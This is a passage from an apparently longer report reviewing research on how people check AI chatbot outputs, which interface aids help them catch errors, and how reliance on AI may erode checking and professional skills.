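In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who visited more AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI search summaries, gave more accurate answers. Visits to ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. The researchers suggest that people could use other AI tools to check a chatbot, but their data only weakly support this.

Suppose Ana consults a second chatbot on every question, Ben never does, and Ana gets more answers right. The second chatbot may have helped her, or she may simply be a more careful reader. One way to tell is to check whether Ana does better on the questions for which she consults more AI sources than usual. Yazan and colleagues made this comparison and found that people who tended to use other AI sources were more accurate overall, but no more accurate on the questions where they used more of them than usual.

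A second AI may still be useful. People may consult one mainly on the questions they find hardest, which would hide any benefit. A better test would randomly give some people a second chatbot and others only a search engine.

Consulting other AI sources was also associated with accuracy only when the first chatbot was right. A second AI that agrees with a correct answer can usefully stop someone from rejecting it. But people need a check most when the first answer is wrong, and in those cases there was no clear relationship. Language models often make the same mistakes, and the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that chatbots tend to get wrong.

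The design also put web search at a disadvantage. For each question, the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so people who searched were likely to find a page that agreed with it. For example, the wrong answer to the forest question was French Guiana, which has more forest per person than any country but is a French territory. In ordinary use, an AI's mistake will often not appear on the web at all, and a search should then be more useful than it was here. The extension also recorded only the addresses people visited, so the researchers could not distinguish someone who read a good source closely from someone who skimmed a bad one.

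### What people say about checking

In May 2025, Google and the Ad Council, an American non-profit that runs public-service advertising, surveyed 1,503 people in the US. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report that 70 percent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents who knew of the technology also described in their own words whether they check its results. Of the 890 who gave usable answers, 75 percent said they checked at least sometimes, including 13 percent who said they always did, and 24 percent said they rarely or never checked.

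These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower click rates for AI Overviews, because the survey counted people and the click studies counted searches. Someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say "sometimes". People may also exaggerate a habit that sounds responsible, and some check without clicking, such as by asking a colleague.

Many of the reasons people gave fit the explanation that they weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. Some checked work they would have to show a client, but not answers they wanted only for fun. One person wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Others had checked at first and stopped once the results seemed reliable, much as the bookkeeper does when the error rate falls.

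About 11 percent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. This saves a lot of effort but catches only errors that look wrong. A user will suspect an AI that says a museum is open from 3 a.m. to 4 a.m., but probably not one that gives last year's hours. As models improve, more of the remaining errors may look plausible, and Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for a suspicious result will miss them.

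In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched sixteen academic researchers spend half an hour on a task of their own with an AI tool of their choice, thinking aloud, and then asked them questions about it. They had not told the participants beforehand that the study was about checking.

Six participants noticed errors and accepted them anyway. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of an AI model and decided the error didn't matter for the task. The same person did check where a dataset came from, because the project depended on it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this kind of weighing, and it seems sensible in these cases.

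Other decisions were riskier. Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their writing. This saves effort if they use little of it, but by the time they write, they may have forgotten which statements they never checked. Another participant looked up one quotation, found it was genuine, and did not check the next two. One genuine quotation is weak evidence about the others, since if one in ten were false, the first would still be genuine nine times out of ten.

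Participants often noticed mistakes about papers they knew but tended to accept summaries of papers they had never read, where they were least able to spot a mistake. Some answers also seemed relevant because they began by repeating the question, and participants realized only later that the rest was about something else.

A study of sixteen people is too small to show how common any of this is. Thinking aloud also reveals only the decisions people are aware of making. The observers missed most of the quick decisions not to check, so the study probably makes checking look more deliberate than it is.

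### Polished work and missing expertise

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examines 9,830 conversations that people had with its AI model Claude during one week in January 2026. About 12 percent of them produced an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations than in others, but questioned the results less. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

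Users may have taken a polished appearance as a sign that the work was right. Anthropic also gives more innocent explanations. People may have tested the program or shown the document to a colleague, which would not appear in the conversation, and facts matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page. The differences are small and only correlational, so they are consistent with polish discouraging checking but do not establish it.

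Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026) reports on interviews that an AI conducted with 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses. Most of those who described their experience used AI daily. About half described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person. The 62 who named an obstacle to judging Claude's work most often cited a lack of expertise, whereas the company had expected a lack of time to be the most common.

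This group is far from typical, and the company was studying its own product. Still, the answer matters for the explanation that people skip checks because of the effort involved, since a check that takes an expert two minutes might take a beginner a week of study. One participant watched gardening videos just to be able to judge Claude's advice about a garden. In eighteen of the accounts, the person had missed an error, and about half of these people said the experience had changed how they worked. They may have raised their estimate of the error rate, though people probably also remember dramatic failures better than ordinary ones.

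### The cost of rejecting right answers

Relying too little on automated outputs can do as much harm as relying on them too much, so more checking is not always the solution. A patient who ignores a correct warning about mixing two medicines may be worse off than one who believes a false warning and asks a pharmacist. A check that confirms an output was right still takes time that the person could have spent on something else.

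Checkers also make mistakes. If *f* is the false-alarm rate and *U* is the cost of wrongly rejecting a correct output, checking pays only when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *U*

Suppose the bookkeeper wrongly "corrects" 1 percent of the amounts that were right, and each of these mistakes also costs $60. Checking then saves money only if the AI's error rate is above about 2.9 percent, compared with 1.9 percent before. At an error rate of 2 percent, checking 1,000 invoices would fix 18 errors and create about 10 new ones. As a system improves, checkers have fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to spoil, so even a small false-alarm rate matters more.

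Yazan and colleagues found signs of both kinds of mistake. When participants thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were more likely to reject its answer. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong and hurt them when it was right. Overall, this suspicion was associated with slightly lower accuracy, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. It would probably do more harm with a chatbot that was usually right. However, participants rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.

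The researchers also count people as under-relying on the chatbot if they searched the web for every question and preferred what they found there. That seems too harsh for this experiment, because it is reasonable to check every answer from a chatbot that is wrong half the time. The mistake is rejecting correct answers after checking them.

Attempts to stop people from accepting an AI's wrong advice can also make them reject more of its right advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who were forced to think before following an AI's advice, for example by having to wait, accepted less wrong advice but also less right advice. A general warning that AI makes mistakes could have the same effect, because it gives people a reason to doubt every answer without indicating which ones are likely to be wrong.

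People would do better to check selectively, which requires knowing where a system tends to fail. Some Americans in Kelley and colleagues' survey said they wanted to know how often AI is wrong and which kinds of answers are more reliable.

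## Which supporting material helps users find errors

An interface can help people check selectively by showing supporting material beside each answer, such as a link, a passage from the source, an explanation or a mark on a doubtful word. Much of this material makes checking faster or easier, but people do not necessarily catch more mistakes with it, and with some kinds they catch fewer.

### Articles, passages and explanations compared

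Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, gave 162 people in the US answers that an AI model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, the answers covered the study's location, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. The researchers had asked the model for plausible mistakes, such as placing a Scottish study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Canada.

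Participants marked each of 15 answers as correct or incorrect. Only one group could open the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, as ranked by a standard search formula that mainly counts shared words. A third group saw an AI-written explanation.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
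| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted (70% were right) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The difference in overall accuracy was small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), and the groups were about equally confident. A designer who considered only speed and overall accuracy might well choose the explanations.

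But the groups made different mistakes. Take 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong. The correct judgements are the wrong answers caught plus the right answers accepted. The answers accepted are the wrong answers missed plus the same right answers. Subtracting one total from the other leaves the wrong answers caught minus those missed, so

wrong answers caught = (30 + correct judgements − answers accepted) / 2

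The explanation group caught (30 + 80.8 − 86.5) / 2, or about 12, of the 30 wrong answers. The passage group caught about 24 and the article group about 22. The explanation group kept its overall score up by almost never rejecting a right answer. Irons and colleagues analyzed the wrong answers separately and confirmed that this group did worse on them than both of the others.

Overall accuracy is even less informative when errors are rare. Suppose only 5 in 100 answers are wrong and people catch and reject answers at the same rates as before. The explanation group would miss 3 errors and wrongly reject 2 right answers, making it 95 percent accurate. The passage group would miss only 1 error but reject 15 right answers, making it 84 percent accurate. Someone who accepted every answer would also score 95 percent. On these figures, passages are the better choice only if a missed error does more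 than six or seven times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That is plausible for a drug dose, where a wrong rejection may just mean a second look, but not for a list of film recommendations.

Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For short facts, such as the location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries that draw on several parts of the text, people with the full article were more accurate than people with an explanation, and slightly more accurate than people with passages, though that last difference could be due to chance. For example, one false list of recommendations combined feeding stations, which resemble the article's real advice, with an invented public education campaign. People who saw only three paragraphs could not tell whether the rest of the article mentioned a campaign. People with passages accepted fewer of these longer answers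 than people with the article, perhaps because they rejected whatever the passages did not confirm. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

The explanations were also biased. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, the model was prompted to "justify why this answer is appropriate", though it still explained why some wrong answers were wrong. The experiment therefore mostly tests the effect of an AI arguing for an answer rather than looking for mistakes.

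### Finding evidence and giving a verdict

Irons and colleagues explain their results by citing earlier research on automation, which found that automating the search for information usually helps people, but automating the decision makes them worse at noticing errors. Providing passages automated the search and left readers to reach their own verdict, while the explanations recommended one.

The experiment alone cannot establish this, because the people who read an explanation also had no article to compare it with. The lack of an article may have done as much harm as the recommended verdict.

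*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. Its 208 participants saw claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong half the time. All participants could click to open two evidence documents in the same window. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's certainty.

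When people had the evidence close at hand, explanations did not clearly make them more likely to use wrong verdicts. They used 35.5 percent of the wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5 percent with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1 percent with an explanation of the certainty, and chance could account for these differences. Some participants said that reading an explanation helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. This suggests that explanations do the most harm when they replace the evidence.

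But explanations also reduced how much evidence people read. Without an explanation, 83 percent of people opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two explanation groups. The experiment encouraged reading, since judging the AI was the whole task and the documents were on the same screen. Warren and colleagues note that only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on external links in earlier studies. In ordinary use, explanations might therefore reduce reading more than they did here.

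In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine AI answers, some true and some false. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results, and a third had to run a search themselves. Compared with the group that saw only the answers, both other groups rated false answers as less accurate, but only the people who searched for themselves also rated true answers as more accurate.

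Ready-made search results helped people spot false answers about as well as doing their own searches did, which supports automating the search. Doing their own searches may still help people recognize correct answers. However, the researchers required the people in that group to search and upload a screenshot, which few people would do unprompted.

An automated search also has to return enough of the source for users to check the output. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) gives the example of a passage from a police record that named an officer under the heading "Use of force details" but didn't make clear whether the officer had used force. A reader would need the surrounding text to find out.

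### Linking each figure to the data

When an answer links to a whole document, the user has to find the relevant line. Symbolic references instead link each figure in the answer to its exact place in the data. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the method with summaries of basketball games.

Suppose a table records that the visiting team scored 30 points in the first quarter. A model would ordinarily write "30" in its summary. With symbolic references, it writes the name of the table cell instead, and a separate program replaces the name with the cell's contents. The reader sees "30" and can hover over it to see which cell it came from. The model can also write a calculation, such as the sum of the first two quarters, and the result then links to both numbers.

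The model cannot miscopy a figure that the program fills in, but it can still refer to the wrong cell or describe the right number incorrectly. In a check of 20 summaries, more than 99 percent of the references led to the right cell. A simple program that searched the table for matching values after the model had written the text found the right cell less than half the time, because the same number often appears in several cells.

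Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then asked 60 people to judge summaries with and without the links. They created errors by replacing a reference with one to a different cell that had a similar value. People with links took 20 percent less time and were 5 percent more confident, but found no more errors.

Saving time could still lead people to catch more errors in practice. For example, if links cut the cost of each of the bookkeeper's checks from $1 to 80 cents, checking would become worthwhile at an error rate of about 1.5 percent instead of 1.9 percent. The experiment could not measure this benefit because all participants were asked to check.

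Links are less reliable when the model decides what to highlight. In *HoT* (2025), the model repeats the question, highlights its key facts, and highlights where the answer uses them. Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes for each. With highlights, they took about 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They recognized 84 percent of the right answers, up from 79 percent, but caught 55 percent of the wrong ones, down from 72 percent.

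If those rates held, highlights would raise overall accuracy whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong, but users would also miss more errors. An answer can highlight every relevant fact and still combine them incorrectly. The highlights make it look well grounded, and a hurried reader may not check how the facts were combined.

More detailed links may not change what people do, either. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) split AI answers about scientific papers into separate claims and matched each one with evidence from the papers. It also listed claims in the papers that the answers had left out, which ordinary citations cannot show. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but they did not edit more of its text. Many found the interface cluttered, and they were short of time. The study measured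 how much text they changed, not whether their changes fixed more of the AI's mistakes.

### Marking uncertain words

Even with a good link, users don't know which statements to check first. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) criticizes the citations in ChatGPT and NotebookLM for this reason and proposes directing readers to the parts of a summary most likely to be wrong. A common way to do this is to mark the words with the highest model uncertainty.

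A language model writes in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each token it might write next. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, combined these probabilities into a score for each word by averaging their logarithms. If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its score is

1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8)^(1/3) ≈ 0.29

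The interface shows this as 29 percent uncertainty and shades the word red, with darker shades for higher scores.

The probability score measures how predictable the wording is, not whether the statement is true. If "large" and "big" would fit a sentence equally well, each may have a low probability even though both are correct. A false date that appears on many web pages may have a high probability.

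Marking can work well when the mark falls on the mistake. In an experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an AI search tool reported a very small cargo space for a large car because it used the figure with the seats up. People were more likely to ask a follow-up question when the tool coloured the figure to show low confidence. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reports that the colouring more than doubled people's accuracy when the tool was wrong.

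Later trials are less encouraging. Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them an AI's answers, half of them wrong. People who saw marked words agreed with the AI 73 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who saw no marks. Agreement rose by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, and accuracy did not improve. Perhaps the unmarked words seemed more reliable. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer did not improve accuracy either.

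*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested marked words with about 400 people on two tasks, answering logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimating the number of objects in a picture. The marks did not improve performance on either task. On the logic questions, only a plain reminder to verify the advice made people better at deciding when to follow it. The researchers suspect this effect would fade as users got used to the reminder.

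Marking parts of an output may work better if the marks predict what needs correcting. In an experiment with programmers that Passi and colleagues describe, marking improbable code was no better than marking nothing. Marking code that programmers would probably need to edit helped them work faster and write code that did better in tests. A company could build such marks from its records of what reviewers have corrected, though the marks would miss new kinds of mistakes.

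### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is a way of making people think before they follow an AI's advice, for example by having them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. A disagreement then gives them a reason to look again. If they saw the AI's answer first, it might influence theirs, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the AI was right.

In their 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues had some people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, made others wait for it and let others ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation at once. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which makes it hard to persuade people to use them.

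Answering before seeing an AI's advice helps less when people cannot do the task, because people who are usually wrong learn little from disagreeing with the AI. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice, which was right about half the time. On the logic questions, participants got 36 percent right at first and 46 percent right after seeing the advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, they would have gotten 62 percent right. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it cannot show how much answering first helped.

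People may also put less effort into their own first answer when they expect to see an AI's answer afterward. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered ten rounds of questions in an experiment. The group that saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence gave their own first answers faster than the other groups did, possibly because they had learned that help was coming and tried less hard. Seeing the AI's confidence also seemed to make them considerably more confident in their own answers.

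Even when the method works, it uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, because the user does the whole task. It therefore suits a few important decisions, such as a doctor's reading of a worrying scan, better than hundreds of routine ones.

### Showing the case for and against

A one-sided explanation gives the user reasons to accept an answer and leaves them to think of the objections, while a two-sided explanation includes the objections too. For the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as was used to build it, a two-sided explanation might mention that this can be true of a badly placed windmill, but that a well-placed one can generate that much within three years.

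Passi and colleagues report that in a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, two-sided explanations raised accuracy by about 20 percent when the one-sided explanation was wrong. Passi and colleagues also warn that people find such explanations convincing even when they contain contradictions or made-up information.

Two of the 2026 experiments included something similar. One of Villavicencio and colleagues' displays showed the AI's main claim surrounded by arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. This display did not improve accuracy, and people checked less. They clicked on a source for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for people with no uncertainty display, and searched the web for 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. One participant didn't verify anything because the AI seemed to "summarize all key information". Seeing objections may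 make people feel they have already weighed the evidence.

Warren and colleagues tested explanations of certainty that listed where the evidence agreed with a claim and where it conflicted. People who saw these explanations used slightly fewer wrong verdicts than people who saw one-sided ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Some found the two-sided explanations contradictory and confusing.

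These displays also showed uncertainty scores, so they do not isolate the effect of two-sided explanations. But in each case the same model produced both sides, and users cannot benefit from an argument it leaves out. A two-sided explanation is more useful if each argument leads to a passage the user can read, as in Warren and colleagues' explanations.

### Whether a second AI can be the check

Most people don't have time to check every statement in a long answer, but a second AI can. In the study of Google's AI Overviews, a language model compared about 98,000 claims with the cited pages, and its verdicts held up when people rechecked a sample.

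An AI can also help people find errors themselves. Passi and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find 50 percent more mistakes in AI-written summaries. In another experiment, people who received a relevant background fact agreed with 47 percent of wrong outputs, while people without one agreed with 61 percent. However, incorrect background information also made people more confident in their judgements.

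Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against relying on AI checks. Developers may ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, estimate the model's confidence, or have another model judge the answer. Liu and colleagues argue that these methods measure what is happening inside the models rather than whether the answer is true. If the training data contained a consistent mistake, every attempt may repeat it. They also cite evidence that models favour longer answers and their own when judging, and sometimes make their reasoning worse when they try to correct it.

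Much of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 models, so the failure rates are probably out of date, but the argument about shared mistakes does not depend on them. Liu and colleagues propose recording an AI's reasoning as separate claims, with evidence and stated limits, so that people can approve or reject them and later users can see who checked what. This would spread the work of human checking over many users, but only for claims that come up repeatedly.

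The disagreement depends largely on what the second AI can compare the answer with. The model in the AI Overviews study had the cited pages, so it could find a mismatch even if it had learned the same false fact as Google's model. A chatbot that answers from memory has no pages to check against. This may be one reason people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual.

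Users can quickly confirm a critique from the second AI such as "the article puts the study in Scotland, in the second paragraph", but a verdict that the answer is correct, with a fluent explanation, gives them nothing to look up. In the CSIRO experiment, people who saw such explanations missed about 60 percent of the wrong answers. An AI instructed to look for errors would probably have done better, but the experiment did not include one.

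A second AI is most useful for deciding where people should look. Suppose a report contains 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong. The AI flags 80 percent of the wrong claims (16) and 5 percent of the right ones (49), or 65 in total. A person checks those 65 against the sources and catches 90 percent of the errors among them, or about 14. If the same person checked 65 claims chosen at random, they would find about 1 error.

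If the second AI shares the first one's mistake on half of the wrong claims and flags none of those, the person finds about 7 errors instead of 14. This is still much better than random checking, but 12 of the errors are among the unflagged claims, and a reader who treats those claims as approved will miss them. Also checking a random sample of the unflagged claims against the sources would give some idea of how many errors the AI had missed.

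## How checking skill is lost

Someone who checks the claims an AI has flagged still has to be able to recognize an error. Using AI may weaken that ability. But people can do badly without AI for several reasons, and most studies cannot distinguish between those reasons.

### Decay, missed learning and lapses of attention

A skill can decay when people stop practising it, or fail to form when learners hand over the work that would have taught them. People whose skill is intact can also stop paying attention because they expect the software to catch whatever they miss. Practice should restore a decayed skill, but it won't do much for an expert who has stopped paying attention. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, similarly distinguish a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated from one who defers to the aid and one who has lost track of the situation.

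Suppose an airport gives its baggage screeners software that marks suspicious bags. After six months, the airport switches off the marks and tests how many dangerous items the screeners find. These invented results show what each kind of loss would look like.

| What has happened | Before the software | On an ordinary shift, six months later | The next day, with a bonus for accuracy | Similar screeners who never had the software |
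|---|---|---|---|---|
| A veteran's skill has decayed | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| A veteran's attention has lapsed | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| A recruit's skill has not formed | 20% | 35% | 35% | 70% |

On an ordinary shift, the two veterans perform the same. The bonus shows which one has lost the skill, because only the one who still has it can do better by paying attention. The recruit has improved, so the problem is visible only when compared with recruits who learned without the software. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes *K*₀ for what a person can do unaided at the start and *K*₁ for what they can do unaided later. The software's effect is the change in *K* for its users minus the change for the comparison group. For the recruit, that is (35 − 20) − (70 − 20), or a loss of 35 percentage points.

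A good study would therefore test people before they use the aid, choose at random who gets it, and test everyone without it during the period of use and soon after it ends. A late test can miss decay because practice without the aid may restore the skill. Fan points out that companies' records of AI use cannot replace such tests, since they show what people produce with AI and not what they can do alone.

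### Colonoscopies in Poland, Norway and Japan

The closest evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. The system switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval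 for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. At the centre with the highest initial rate, the rate fell by 12.1 points from 39.7 percent. If that starting rate was partly luck, some of the fall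 would have happened anyway.

The examinations with AI are also hard to interpret. Their detection rate was 25.3 percent, above 22.4 percent but below the 28.4 percent the doctors achieved before they had any AI. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful even when the AI was helping, but the rates would look the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Even if AI caused the fall, skill decay is unlikely to be the reason. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and the doctors were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue, when discussing other explanations, that the skills of such experienced doctors would probably not change much in so short a time. They suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with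 AI. The doctors could see when the AI was off, so any such lapse would have to carry over from the days when it was on.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is quicker to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

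| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies measured different things. But AI had not helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The phase after AI was also meant to last at least 100 examinations per doctor, long enough to recover a weakened skill. Some of the less experienced doctors did far fewer, in one case only 14.

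Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the effect is temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) makes this less convincing. It followed a centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms, and detection in the other rooms did not decline between 2021 and 2023, while the AI remained in use. However, the study had no group that never used AI, and the doctors may have been improving for other reasons, which could hide a small loss.

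There is little evidence that AI has caused lasting decay in this skill. Whether doctors have lost skill or only attention matters for choosing a remedy, but in either case, an adenoma they miss on a day without AI may develop into cancer.

### Judging the news with a chatbot's help

Unaided performance also fell in a month-long experiment at the MIT Media Lab, but the fall looks more like a lapse than a lost skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, revised their judgements, and then judged new items alone.

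Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy on new items, which people judged just after the discussions, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline "compared to before the study started", but the baseline was the new items in the first session, which people judged after they had already talked to the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help that day, is a better measure of lasting ability. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.127).

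People therefore did worse late in a session than at its start, and seem to have partly recovered by the next one. Rani and colleagues attribute at least some of the decline to short-term dependence or fatigue. Almost all of the decline came from fake items. Accuracy on real items didn't improve, though it should have if participants had become readier to call things real.

The experiment had no group that judged the news for a month without AI, so boredom or harder items could explain part of the decline. Of the 105 people recruited in the US and Britain, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. The experiment used only 49 news items, and the researchers had removed six others because the chatbot got them wrong, so the 21-point gain reflects help from an unusually reliable chatbot.

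People may not notice whether they are learning. Over the month, 18 of the 67 participants went from doubting the chatbot to trusting it, and some of them said it had taught them to spot false news, although average unaided accuracy had not improved.

### Programmers and students who learn with AI

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop a skill from forming, because researchers have randomly assigned learners to work with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers were new to Trio, though more than half had coded for at least seven years. Half of the participants could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

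In a study by Shen and Tamkin, people who programmed with AI help scored 50 percent on a quiz afterward, and those who programmed without it scored 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to check an AI's program. The AI group finished the programming task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

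How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups by pattern of use. In three groups, people left most of the thinking to the AI, and average quiz scores ranged from 24 to 39 percent. In the other three, people asked about concepts or had the AI explain its code, and average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent. The groups were tiny, and the people who asked for explanations may already have been keener learners. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it did not measure whether the AI users would have caught up with more experience of Trio.

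Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested a change in the AI's design. Nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. All the students then took an exam without AI. Fan gives the results relative to the group that never had AI.

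| | Practice with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor limited to hints | 127% better | No detectable harm |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both groups were learning well. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the study, suggests in its abstract that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The hints did no detectable harm on the exam, but this doesn't show that they helped students learn.

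Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), with 211 participants, in which access to AI raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. People who had asked the AI to explain things gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. In other trials that Fan cites, with 1,222 participants in total, AI lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

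These results all fit the idea that people learn what they work out for themselves. But participants in those two sets of trials chose how to use the AI, so their habits may reflect existing differences between them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. People who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not, but weaker solvers may have asked more often. Bastani and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because students did not choose which version they got.

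### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors or programmers have relied on AI, and some of their skills fade more than others. Gan and Gan summarize a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the mental skills that manual flight requires, such as knowing where the aircraft is and what has to happen next. Gan and Gan also cite research on other kinds of work, in which unused skills that depended on thinking or accuracy decayed faster than physical ones.

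Manual flying skill can fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown precision approach. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. A captain with thousands of hours of mostly automated flight might therefore do worse than a newer pilot who flew by hand last week. However, the study did not assign practice at random, so pilots who fly by hand more often may have been better at it to begin with.

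This is discouraging for people who check AI outputs, since hardly any of that work is physical. An accountant who reviews AI-written tax returns has to know which rules apply and what should appear on the next page, much as a pilot has to know what comes next. As this knowledge fades, the accountant may stay quick with the software and forms, and so may still seem to be in practice.

### When checking needs the skill of doing the work

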